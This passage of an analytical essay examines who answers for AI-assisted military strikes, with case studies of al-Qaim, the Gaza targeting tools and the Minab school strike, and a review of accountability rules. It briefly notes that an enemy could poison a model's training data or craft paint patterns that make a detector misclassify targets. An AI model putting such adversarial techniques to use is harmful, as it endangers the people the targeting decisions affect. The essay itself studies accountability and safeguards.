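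The comparison with dogs has limits, and Wood points out several of them. A fault in shared software can appear in hundreds of drones at once, whereas a dog's mistake is usually confined to that dog. An enemy can also plant misleading examples in a model's training data, and long familiarity with the system would not necessarily reveal them. The analogy also doesn't provide settled rules, because, as Wood concedes, there is a gap in the law on animals in combat too.

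Soldiers' attachment to their machines is another risk. Wood mentions a bomb-disposal soldier who ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. A handler that attached to a system might be slow to report its faults.

Wood and Rebera place responsibility in the decision to use an opaque system, and their default is not to use one. They describe judgment as a limited resource that tiredness and overload can exhaust, and imagine a commander who can manage the present threats but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. She might then let an opaque system launch interceptors at incoming missiles so that she can concentrate on decisions that need more care. In their view, machines can take over the tasks of a role but never the responsibility, which an organisation can only redistribute among people.

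This explains how someone can be to blame for an error she could not foresee, if she should have foreseen that using the system was unwise. It also moves the blame to a decision that people usually make earlier and with more time. However, the commander has to assess her own judgment just as it is failing, and tired people are notoriously bad at this. Wood and Rebera partly answer this worry by proposing that superiors withhold such systems from officers who lack the necessary character.

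Wood and Rebera hold that good judgment depends on trained intuition, which nobody can reduce to rules. An officer might then defend her decision by saying she knew from experience that it was safe. That may be true, but a court or board of inquiry would have about as little to examine as it would with a score of 0.93.

### The moral crumple zone

Appointing a responsible person can also put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which blame falls on the nearest human, who had little control over an automated system. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the human operator takes the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched itself off after ice blocked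 the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at that height suddenly had to take over. Much of the public discussion was about their errors.

The lieutenant who spent 40 seconds on the bakery could easily end up in the same position. The log shows his name and the time he clicked. The officials who set the threshold, approved the daily quota or bought a detector that nobody had tested in cities are much less directly connected to the strike. If a ministry punished only him, somebody would have answered for the strike, but the people with the most power to prevent the next one might change nothing.

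Sparrow thought an army could ensure that someone answered for an autonomous weapon by always holding the commanding officer responsible, but only at the risk of punishing officers for things they could not control. Automation bias makes it harder to tell whether the person closest to the decision deserves the blame. An officer who stopped paying attention may be at fault, but so may the superior who gave him hundreds of outputs to approve in one shift, almost all of them correct.

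The handler proposal can be abused in the same way. A handler has real control if she can refuse a strike and has time to consider it. But if her commander demands hundreds of approvals an hour and removes handlers who object, her role is mainly to take the blame if a strike goes wrong.

### Whether someone must answer for every death

Sparrow argues that respect for the people killed in war requires someone to answer for their deaths. He says an army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. He also makes the practical point that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying those responsible. He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, and objects only to weapons that typically have this result. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel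 mines, because nobody decides who will step on one.

With this allowance, Sparrow's own principle doesn't forbid an opaque weapon if most of its detector's errors are of known types and people can answer for accepting them, because unforeseeable errors are then the exception. It would forbid a weapon that a force had barely tested and whose errors were nearly all surprises.

Others deny that a gap is always a serious problem. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. John Danaher went further in a 2022 article, arguing that some gaps are welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices in which every option wrongs someone, such as which of two wounded soldiers to evacuate in the only helicopter. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare a person a heavy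 moral burden and the blame that people are often too quick to assign.

His argument is more convincing for the helicopter than for the bakery. Both soldiers belong to the force that uses the machine and might have agreed to such a procedure beforehand, but the people in the bread queue had no say in which detector the army bought. The army would benefit if nobody could be blamed, and it could make such cases more common by testing less.

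In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) defend the use of some autonomous weapons and argue that the crucial moral question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly, not whether someone is responsible. Suppose an autonomous weapon wrongly kills civilians in one of every 1,000 engagements, and human crews would do so in five. Over 2,000 engagements, the expected number of such errors would be two for the weapon and ten for the crews. A ban based on the responsibility gap would ensure that there was a person to blame, but it would also lead to eight more fatal errors. That is a serious objection to the ban if the error rates hold outside tests.

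Sparrow could reply that respect for people is not a matter of counting deaths. But in his later paper *Robots and respect*, he concedes that the strongest form of this argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the weapon is only a tool a commander uses to kill, the case depends on largely conventional ideas about what respect requires. He still thinks those ideas are enough to justify a ban.

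The relatives still have a claim to an explanation even when the error rate is low. Officials could tell them who chose the weapon, what error rate they accepted and why. But if the model is opaque, officials may be unable to say why it picked this building.

### When a person makes the final decision

The argument is weaker for decision support, because people can often catch an error they could not have foreseen, as the colonel could have with the drone. Nobody has that chance with an autonomous weapon after launch, so responsibility has to rest on earlier choices about where to send it, for how long and against which targets. A commander who releases one over open sea for 20 minutes has a fair idea of what it might hit. If she releases it over a city for a day, there is far more room for mistakes nobody had thought of, and she may well deserve blame for choosing the city. But a careful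 commander's weapon could also kill civilians in a place that had seemed safe, because of a fault nobody knew about, and then it may be correct to conclude that nobody is to blame.

A human decision is not always a check on the AI. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to label approaching aircraft as friend or foe and estimate how dangerous they are. If the pilot has seconds to decide and no other information, he formally makes the decision, but the display determines what he decides. Sparrow also expects armed forces to drop human approval over time, because combat is getting faster and an enemy can jam the link to the operator.

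Matthias argues that having an expert confirm every diagnosis made by the lung cancer program would solve the problem of responsibility, but clinics would use the program precisely because they had no expert. An army that buys software because its analysts can't keep up with the data has the same difficulty. Decision support avoids this problem only if the person has information from another source, enough time to use it, and the authority to refuse. An analyst who receives a score based on thousands of intercepted calls in a language she doesn't speak may have none of these.

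### Four gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps, only one of which concerns blame, and attributes them to different sources, only some of them technical. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for the harm. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own part in the harm to others, while in a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from public institutions. In an active responsibility gap, people fail to recognise or carry out their duty to prevent harm.

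| Gap | How it could arise in a strike on a bakery | How much depends on model opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Everyone took proper care, but nobody could have known about vents | Much, if the type of error was unforeseeable; little, if people knew about it |
| Moral accountability | The lieutenant can say only that the score was high | Much |
| Public accountability | The ministry will not say which system it used | Little, unless officials want to explain and cannot |
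| Active responsibility | No office makes sure that test warnings reach the staff | Little |

The colonel in the original example was probably negligent, so there is no gap in culpability, but the other three gaps could still exist. She might be unable to explain why the building was on her list, her government might say nothing, and the office that wrote the test report might never have thought it was responsible for warning her. A better explainability method would help her explain the strike, but it would do nothing about the government's silence and very little to change what the office sees as its job.

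### The Patriot shootdowns

The 2003 Patriot accidents show that responsibility can spread widely even when a system doesn't use a deep network. In March, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. In April, another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot. Patriot's software classified objects by criteria that engineers could read, such as how the objects flew.

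A British board of inquiry examined the loss of the Tornado, which Patriot had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The board found that the criteria for this classification were very broad because they covered missiles worldwide instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, which limited what it could learn from other units. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had prepared them more to react quickly to threats than to question the classification on the screen.

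Different people were responsible for each of these failings. Someone had chosen the criteria, someone else had designed the training, and others had deployed the battery without all its equipment or maintained the aircraft. The soldiers who fired had followed their procedures, but as the nearest humans they would have made a convenient moral crumple zone. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that responsibility is harder to assign in more complex systems. Patriot's complexity was mainly organisational. Wood similarly blames the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an airliner on poor cooperation between people, machines and units, and doubts that a more explainable system would have prevented it.

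Because Patriot's criteria were readable, the board could say why the system had labelled the Tornado a missile and recommend narrower criteria. With a deep network, investigators might first have had to find the reason by experiment. But knowing the reason did not lead the board to one culprit. It still had to ask who had approved such broad criteria, and why a crew with a minute to decide had so little other information.

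## What could be reconstructed after AI-assisted strikes

The British board could explain the loss of the Tornado because engineers could read Patriot's criteria and the board could examine the crew's actions and equipment. Outsiders know much less about recent strikes in which armed forces used, or may have used, learned models. Most of the public evidence concerns American air strikes on al-Qaim in Iraq, Israel's campaign in Gaza, and an American missile attack on a school in Minab, Iran. This evidence consists of official statements, leaks, satellite pictures and interviews with witnesses and relatives, because neither the American nor the Israeli government has published what its software produced.

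### Al-Qaim, February 2024

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, American aircraft attacked seven facilities in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a drone attack that had killed three US service members in Jordan. Central Command counted more than 85 targets. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in the Iraqi border town of al-Qaim when, according to his brother, a strike hit a parked car a few metres from him. In 2025 the Pentagon accepted that the operation had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified that civilian as al-Rawi. His family has a letter of condolence dated 29 January 2025. The general who signed it did not explain how al-Rawi had died or who would be held responsible, and his brother says the US military has paid the family nothing.

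These facts are fairly secure, but there is some doubt about al-Rawi's status. Airwars notes in its separate assessment of the strikes that one local source listed him among the dead of a militia brigade. Most sources described him as a civilian, and the Pentagon's acceptance supports them.

Central Command has made conflicting statements about whether a model helped to select the target. Schuyler Moore said that computer vision had helped with more than 85 strikes, and The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* reports that she was talking about those of 2 February. Her figure matches Central Command's count for the whole operation, so it appears to include al-Qaim. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death two years later, a spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found no indication of AI at any point in the targeting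 process, then added that Central Command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

Both replies can be true only if the investigators had no record that would have revealed AI's involvement. In that case, finding no sign of it does not rule it out. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-casualty assessments, which did not examine the technology used in choosing targets.

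Without such a record, nobody outside Central Command can tell which step of Boyd's loop failed. A vision model might have mistaken the car for something else at the observation step. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30 per cent in deserts like western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. Air Force Times attributes a figure that low to Pentagon data on bad weather and poor visibility in general. The car may instead have been a legitimate target that al-Rawi happened to be near. The failure would then be at the decision step, where somebody should have checked who was around. Stored weapons may have made the damage worse, since local people told Reuters that armed groups kept large amounts of them in the neighbourhood, and American officials reported secondary explosions. The planners may not have chosen the target in advance, since an unnamed American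 official said that aircraft also attacked a few targets that appeared as the mission began.

A heat map would help only if a model had made a mistake about the car and investigators knew there was a detection to explain. They would have been helped far more by a line in the target's file giving the detection's number, the model's version and the name of the analyst who checked it. Whitworth, then the NGA's director, said in 2025 that the agency had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. That disclosure won't help an investigator if it is lost when somebody copies the coordinates into another file.

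Moore had also told Bloomberg that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off". If Central Command can't tell which strikes began with a detection, it can't test that claim against its own record of civilian deaths.

### Gaza from 2023

Reports about Gaza describe the software in much more detail, but most of that detail comes from anonymous sources. According to accounts summarised by Airwars, Israeli forces used a machine-learning platform called the Gospel to produce potential targets so quickly that officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory". Another tool, Lavender, at one stage marked 37,000 people as potential targets because of their apparent links to Hamas. One intelligence source said he spent 20 seconds on each target and contributed nothing except a stamp of approval.

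The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham revealed Lavender in +972 Magazine in April 2024. His sources told him that officers had checked a sample by hand and found about 90 per cent of the labels correct, and that the person reviewing a name often confirmed only that the target was a man. If the same error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Nobody has published how many people on the list the army attacked, so the number of wrongful deaths can't be worked out from this figure. The error rate also depends on what counts as a correct label, since two analysts could easily disagree about a man who had left Hamas years earlier.

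At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly a month for 30 officers working seven hours a day. A large army at war could probably find 30 officers. If the reports are right, the short reviews reflected a decision about how much checking was worth the officers' time. Commanders would object that a target may move house while his name waits for review.

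Israel disputes the central claim. Its military said in 2024 that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, and that the tool in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) notes that Israel has released little information about how its systems work and has argued that it does not use AI to select targets without human involvement. Abraham's sources do not contradict this argument, since they described officers approving the names. They disagree with the military about whether the software rated people and how much checking the approval involved. A log of when each officer opened and approved each file would largely settle how much checking took place.

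If the reports are accurate, the failures lay in orientation, when people were labeled members of Hamas, and in decision, when officers approved them as targets in 20 seconds. An explanation could have helped more here than in al-Qaim. Software that rates people is well suited to a readable model, and an officer who saw that a man's score came mostly from a second-hand phone might have objected. But she could hardly have done so in 20 seconds, and an officer whose only task was to confirm the target's sex had no use for an explanation.

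An inquiry into who is answerable could start with the sample used to check the list. Somebody saw an accuracy figure of about 90 per cent and allowed the army to use the list. Without learning how the software scored anyone, the inquiry could ask that person why one error in ten was acceptable and who decided on such a short review. The family of a particular man would need more, because they could not learn from the average error rate why he was on the list.

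### How the school in Minab became a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in the southern city of Minab while children were inside. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but its investigators have reconstructed most of the chain of errors, according to officials who took part in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Their account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

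The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American databases listed the site as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the compound and had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The Slovenian outlet 24ur reports in *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo* that the school also had a website and a Google Maps entry.

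An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main database planners use for targeting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that this database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry.

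Accounts of the satellite images are not quite consistent. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. Imagery of that age would date from early 2019 and should have shown what was visible in 2018. The image may have been older than reported or too blurred, or nobody may have recognised what was in it. An older image would suggest a fault in supplying imagery to the planners, whereas failure to recognise the playground would suggest a fault in analysis. The image's date and catalogue number would probably settle the question, but they are not public.

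In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Staff entered the school's site in Maven under its old classification, along with many other potential targets, and Maven's output included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. According to The New Indian Express, which also draws on Bloomberg's reporting, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the proposal, and confidence in the classification remained high throughout.

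Two further checks might have caught the error. Civilian-harm specialists, who map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to attack, did not review the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut such teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. The specialists' review was customary but not compulsory, and it is unclear whether they would have questioned the site. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that current and former officials think the wider programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the preceding year. The second check, target vetting, tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is also optional, and it is not publicly known whether Central Command used it.

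| Step | What seems to have gone wrong | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Planners relied on old satellite images | Unnamed officials; newer commercial images are public |
| Orient | The database kept the military label, and the 2019 note stayed in another system | Unnamed officials |
| Decide | Maven recommended the site, reviewers accepted the label, and no civilian-harm specialist took part | Unnamed officials |
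| Act | The missiles hit the building at which their operators had aimed them | United Nations investigators |

### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half, but that rate is a misleading guide to how much attention the Minab compound received. Albergotti's sources say that the compound was probably on a target list the United States had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strikes. Reviewers could work in parallel, so if 50 teams had each worked for 24 hours over two days, they would have had 72 minutes per target. The real number of teams is secret, but finding the school on a public map would have taken a few minutes.

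The Decoder repeats reports that Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The officials describe the Minab site, at least, as already in the files. The two accounts are compatible if "suggested" means that the software selected and ranked entries from an existing list.

Haste still did some damage, because staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste is harder to excuse when forces strike planned targets than when they are under attack, especially if their government chose when to start. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was Project Maven's first director, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting was a neglected career that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, so part of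 the problem long predated the deadline.

### Disputes about the cause and the death toll

Early reports differed on what the planners thought they were attacking. One person told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the building had been listed as a factory and was an approved target. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether the missiles had missed it. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school itself was the intended point of impact. This finding rules out a stray missile but does not establish that the planners knew the building was a school.

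Officials also disagreed about AI. In March, some told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and attributed it to "human error in wartime", a phrase Klare quotes. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and analyse images, and he argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. By September, officials from the inquiry said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. It is unclear why those staff had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.

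These accounts can be reconciled. The wrong label was in the database before Maven processed it, so a model need not have produced it. But staff who believed that the software was checking the data had less reason to check it themselves. Albergotti is right that software can compare old and new images quickly, but by his own account, reviewers would normally have requested such a comparison only after noticing something odd.

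According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir denies responsibility for the data that go into Maven and for spotting errors in them, and says nothing shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that users of such tools often come to rely on them in ways the contract does not cover. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. An unnamed person familiar with the work said it has already caught some anomalies. If so, the company could probably have built such a check earlier, although nobody has shown that its contract required one.

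The UN mission's findings were much harsher. *UN mission*, in The Times of Israel, reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building, and that its failure to update its databases and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence". *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

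The mission interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, photographs, videos and expert advice. It did not list American targeting records among its sources, so its finding of awareness seems to rest largely on how visible the school was. If Bloomberg's account is right, the analyst who noticed the changes did not choose the target, and the people who chose it may never have seen the note. That would make recklessness harder to prove against any one of them, but it hardly helps the government, which had the note in its own files.

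The number of dead varies by source. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156 in April. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) breaks this down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a pregnant teacher's unborn child. The UN mission counted 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead in March, though Gulf News later attributed a figure of 168 to them. American legislators still used 175 in an October letter published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026). The counts of children are closer together, at 120 to 123. Airwars has recorded the names and ages of the dead from open sources (*As the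 Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*).

### What the Pentagon has disclosed

An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school in Minab had been struck. Bloomberg's sources say some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. In July, after the official had spoken to the Associated Press, President Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened in Minab.

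The Pentagon assigned the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. He submitted a first version in April, and Central Command has held it since, according to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. In October, The Straits Times carried Bloomberg's report that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the inquiry's report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*).

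The elections passed without an explanation of the strike, and on 22 November its causes were still listed as undisclosed in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a summary of an article in The Atlantic. None of these accounts mentions disciplinary action, but in November Representative Thomas Massie brought articles of impeachment against Hegseth to the House floor. One of them accuses him of dismantling the safeguards for civilians and cites Minab, according to Tehran Times' *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war*.

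### Whether an explanation would have saved the school

Suppose Maven had shown a perfectly faithful explanation of its recommendation: the site belonged to the Guard's navy, the navy was a priority, and a Tomahawk could reach it. Every reason would have matched the database, so reviewers would have had slightly more cause to approve the strike. A more detailed method, such as a Shapley calculation, might have shown that the recommendation depended mainly on one label, which could have led somebody to ask how old the label was. A date beside the label would have prompted the same question without any calculation, and a link to the 2019 note would probably have answered it.

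The reviews were also less independent than they looked, because the lawyers, imagery specialists and commanders apparently all started from the same database entry. Focus.ua's *Провал розвідки і технологій* reports that an official from the inquiry told Bloomberg they had been confident in their intelligence and had learned from Minab never to be too confident. A reviewer with a fresh satellite image and no knowledge of the old label would have been a better safeguard than another reader of the same file.

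Opacity may have contributed in that Central Command's staff did not know which checks Maven performed and which it left to them. A plain notice that the software did not verify the age of its data might have made this clear, while a heat map or a list of weighted factors would not have. This was a failure of training and documentation, and it could have happened with a system made entirely of hand-written rules.

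On the evidence so far, the inquiry's members traced the main errors through a database entry, an analyst's note, satellite pictures, staffing figures and interviews, without needing to explain a neural network. The same material should identify most of the people who bear some responsibility, including those who maintained the database, reviewed the building without correcting its entry, cut the civilian-harm teams, set the deadline and approved the target. Investigators could also search training material and emails to find out who led the staff to believe that Maven would warn them about outdated intelligence.

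## Secrecy, record-keeping and the rules meant to secure accountability

Accountability requires someone who knows what happened and a forum that can demand to hear it. The officials who investigated the Minab strike seem to know most of what went wrong, but the Pentagon has not published their report, and the Minab families have no forum that can demand an explanation. After the al-Qaim strike, even the military seems not to have known what happened, since Central Command could not say whether a model had helped to choose the target.

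In *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks (2025) describes the problem as one black box inside another. The outer box is the secrecy around national security work, and the inner box is the AI system, whose decisions even its developers may be unable to explain. National security decisions are among the most consequential a government makes, yet the public usually learns least about them, and Deeks thinks AI makes this worse. In a review of the book, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) notes that agencies do most national security work in classified settings.

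The image fits Minab better than al-Qaim. It suggests that people inside the outer box know everything except how the model works, but the investigators of the al-Qaim strike were inside it and found no record either way. Declassifying a file cannot reveal facts that nobody recorded, so missing records need a separate remedy.

### Who can demand an answer

Suppose the families of the people killed in the bakery want to know why the building was on the target list. They might go to a journalist, who asks the army whether a model flagged it. The army replies that its targeting methods are secret. A formal request fails too, because American freedom-of-information law exempts classified material. The journalist can still interview witnesses and buy satellite pictures, but these show what the missile hit, not what was on the colonel's screen. A court might learn more, unless the government invokes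 the state secrets privilege.

Trade secrets can hinder even investigators with a security clearance. If the contract gives the army only the right to use the detector, its own investigators may be able to rerun the bakery image but not inspect the weights or the training images. The supplier can refuse to hand them over or ask for a price nobody budgeted for. Declassification would not necessarily help outsiders either, because a separate exemption in the freedom-of-information law protects companies' commercial secrets. The army and the supplier could each refer the families to the other.

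Legislators on the relevant committees can read secret documents and cut budgets, which makes them the most powerful outside overseers. But they have few technical staff and depend on officials to tell them what to ask about. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) is meant to help by listing what members should ask about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

The Pentagon also has an inspector general, an internal watchdog who reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. The secretary can legally stop an inquiry to protect operational plans or intelligence, but must tell Congress. President Trump dismissed the previous inspector general in January 2025. Just Security, a website on law and national security, reports that appointing a successor took nearly a year and that his earlier ties to the administration have raised doubts about his independence.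 Hegseth also fired the military's top lawyers, who advise commanders on the law of armed conflict, according to The Intercept (2026).

Because all these forums are weakened or shut out, the chain of command mostly judges itself. Even a general who wants an answer faces the inner box, because her staff can tell her the score was 0.93 but can't explain why.

Governments also choose what to disclose. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer gave a sworn statement for a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. The officer said that a government version of the company's chatbot, Grok, had contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours (Just Security, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, 2026). If officials can describe AI's part in a whole campaign in open court, they need a better reason than general secrecy for refusing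 to discuss its part in a single strike.

### What an enemy could learn

There is a good case for some of this secrecy. If the army announced that a roof vent had raised the bakery's score, enemy troops could remove the vents from their weapons stores, or add vents to civilian buildings to provoke attacks on them. An enemy with the model's weights could search on its own computers for a paint pattern that makes the model classify a rocket launcher as a bus. Disclosure would carry some risk even after the detector was retired, because related models may share its weakness.

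This argument justifies much less secrecy than governments maintain. It is hard to see how an enemy could exploit the fact that a model helped select a particular car in 2024, or that nobody kept a log. The argument also does not justify hiding the vent from an investigator with a clearance. Officials might reply that facts that are harmless on their own can be harmful together, since a list of all AI-assisted strikes would show where a force depends on its models and where it does not. That could justify delaying publication by some months, but hardly permanent secrecy. An army could tell the bakery families that a detector had flagged the building by mistake, and tell them who had approved the strike and which checks those people had skipped, while telling only people with a clearance about the vent.

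### What the rules ask for

Lyngaas found no explicit limits in American law on where in the targeting process the military may use AI, apart from the principle that commanders are responsible for lethal decisions. Most of the detail is in the Pentagon's own policies.

An advisory board proposed ethical principles for AI in October 2019, and the Pentagon adopted five of them in February 2020. One is that AI should be "traceable". As CounterPunch quotes it, staff must "possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". The principle also calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. It applies to AI in general, including decision support, but it mainly concerns how developers build a system and what its users understand. An army could document a detector's training data perfectly and still keep no record of which strikes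 the detector contributed to. The Pentagon also decides for itself what counts as an "appropriate" understanding.

It is unclear how much these principles still matter. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 puts speed first and directs officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts with AI suppliers. It describes responsible AI largely as AI free of ideological bias and supplier restrictions, and contains much less about audits.

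Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023, is more specific. It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment". Sponsors of a new weapon must test it realistically, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. In a June 2026 letter to Congress, the advocacy group ARI (2026) still cited the directive as current policy but complained that federal law does not clearly stop autonomous weapons from killing without real human control. The directive does not cover the colonel's detector, because software that suggests a building to a person is not a weapon. The Pentagon enforces the directive on itself, and its deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

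NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021, including one called "explainability and traceability". Under this principle, AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, partly through review procedures and testing by NATO or its members. The wording is broad enough to include decision support and to let a ministry claim compliance after almost any review. NATO cannot penalise a member that does nothing.

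Britain has turned similar principles into instructions. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence rulebook published in November 2024, applies to AI throughout the armed forces, from office software to weapons. The ministry's principles require the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs, and designers to build in ways to make this possible. Under the rulebook, senior officers must take charge of responsible AI in their parts of the ministry, and riskier projects need higher-level approval. An inquiry could therefore identify a named person to question about a system's approval. But because the rulebook is internal policy, a family whose city was bombed could not enforce it in court.

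The most ambitious effort concerns autonomous weapons and falls under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent three years discussing elements of a possible new instrument and, according to its chair, adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported that early that year some participants complained that a draft had dropped agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, and wanted it restored.

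The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November after an all-night session. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had asked for formal negotiations on a binding treaty, and about 100 supported binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian, emphasizes Russia's objections. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

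The conference settled for a two-year mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. Experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. A binding protocol remains possible, but for now the convention obliges nobody to record or explain anything about an autonomous weapon, and it would not cover decision support even if the talks succeeded. States discussed military AI more widely at informal UN exchanges in June 2026, but these could not create obligations. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for those exchanges, deals with AI that helps to decide whom to target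 and how to weigh civilian harm.

| Rule | What it asks for | Who must provide it | Decision support | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's "traceable" principle, 2020 | Staff who understand the system, and auditable methods and data sources | Developers and users | Yes | The Pentagon |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Realistic tests, senior review and room for human judgment | Sponsors of a weapon | No | The Pentagon |
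| NATO principle, 2021 | Understandable, transparent AI | Each member and NATO's own bodies | Yes | Nobody |
| JSP 936, 2024 | Understanding of systems and outputs, and senior officers in charge | Ministry of Defence staff | Yes | The ministry |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, 2026 mandate | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | No | Nobody yet |

None of these rules specifies what records a force must keep about a single strike, so an army could follow all of them and still give the answer that Central Command gave about al-Qaim.

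### What happened to a rule with a law behind it

American policy on civilian casualties is a test of whether a statute makes a difference. Federal law requires the Pentagon to have such a policy and to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In 2022 the Pentagon published a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions for reducing and investigating harm to civilians. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) reported on the Pentagon's progress in carrying out the plan.

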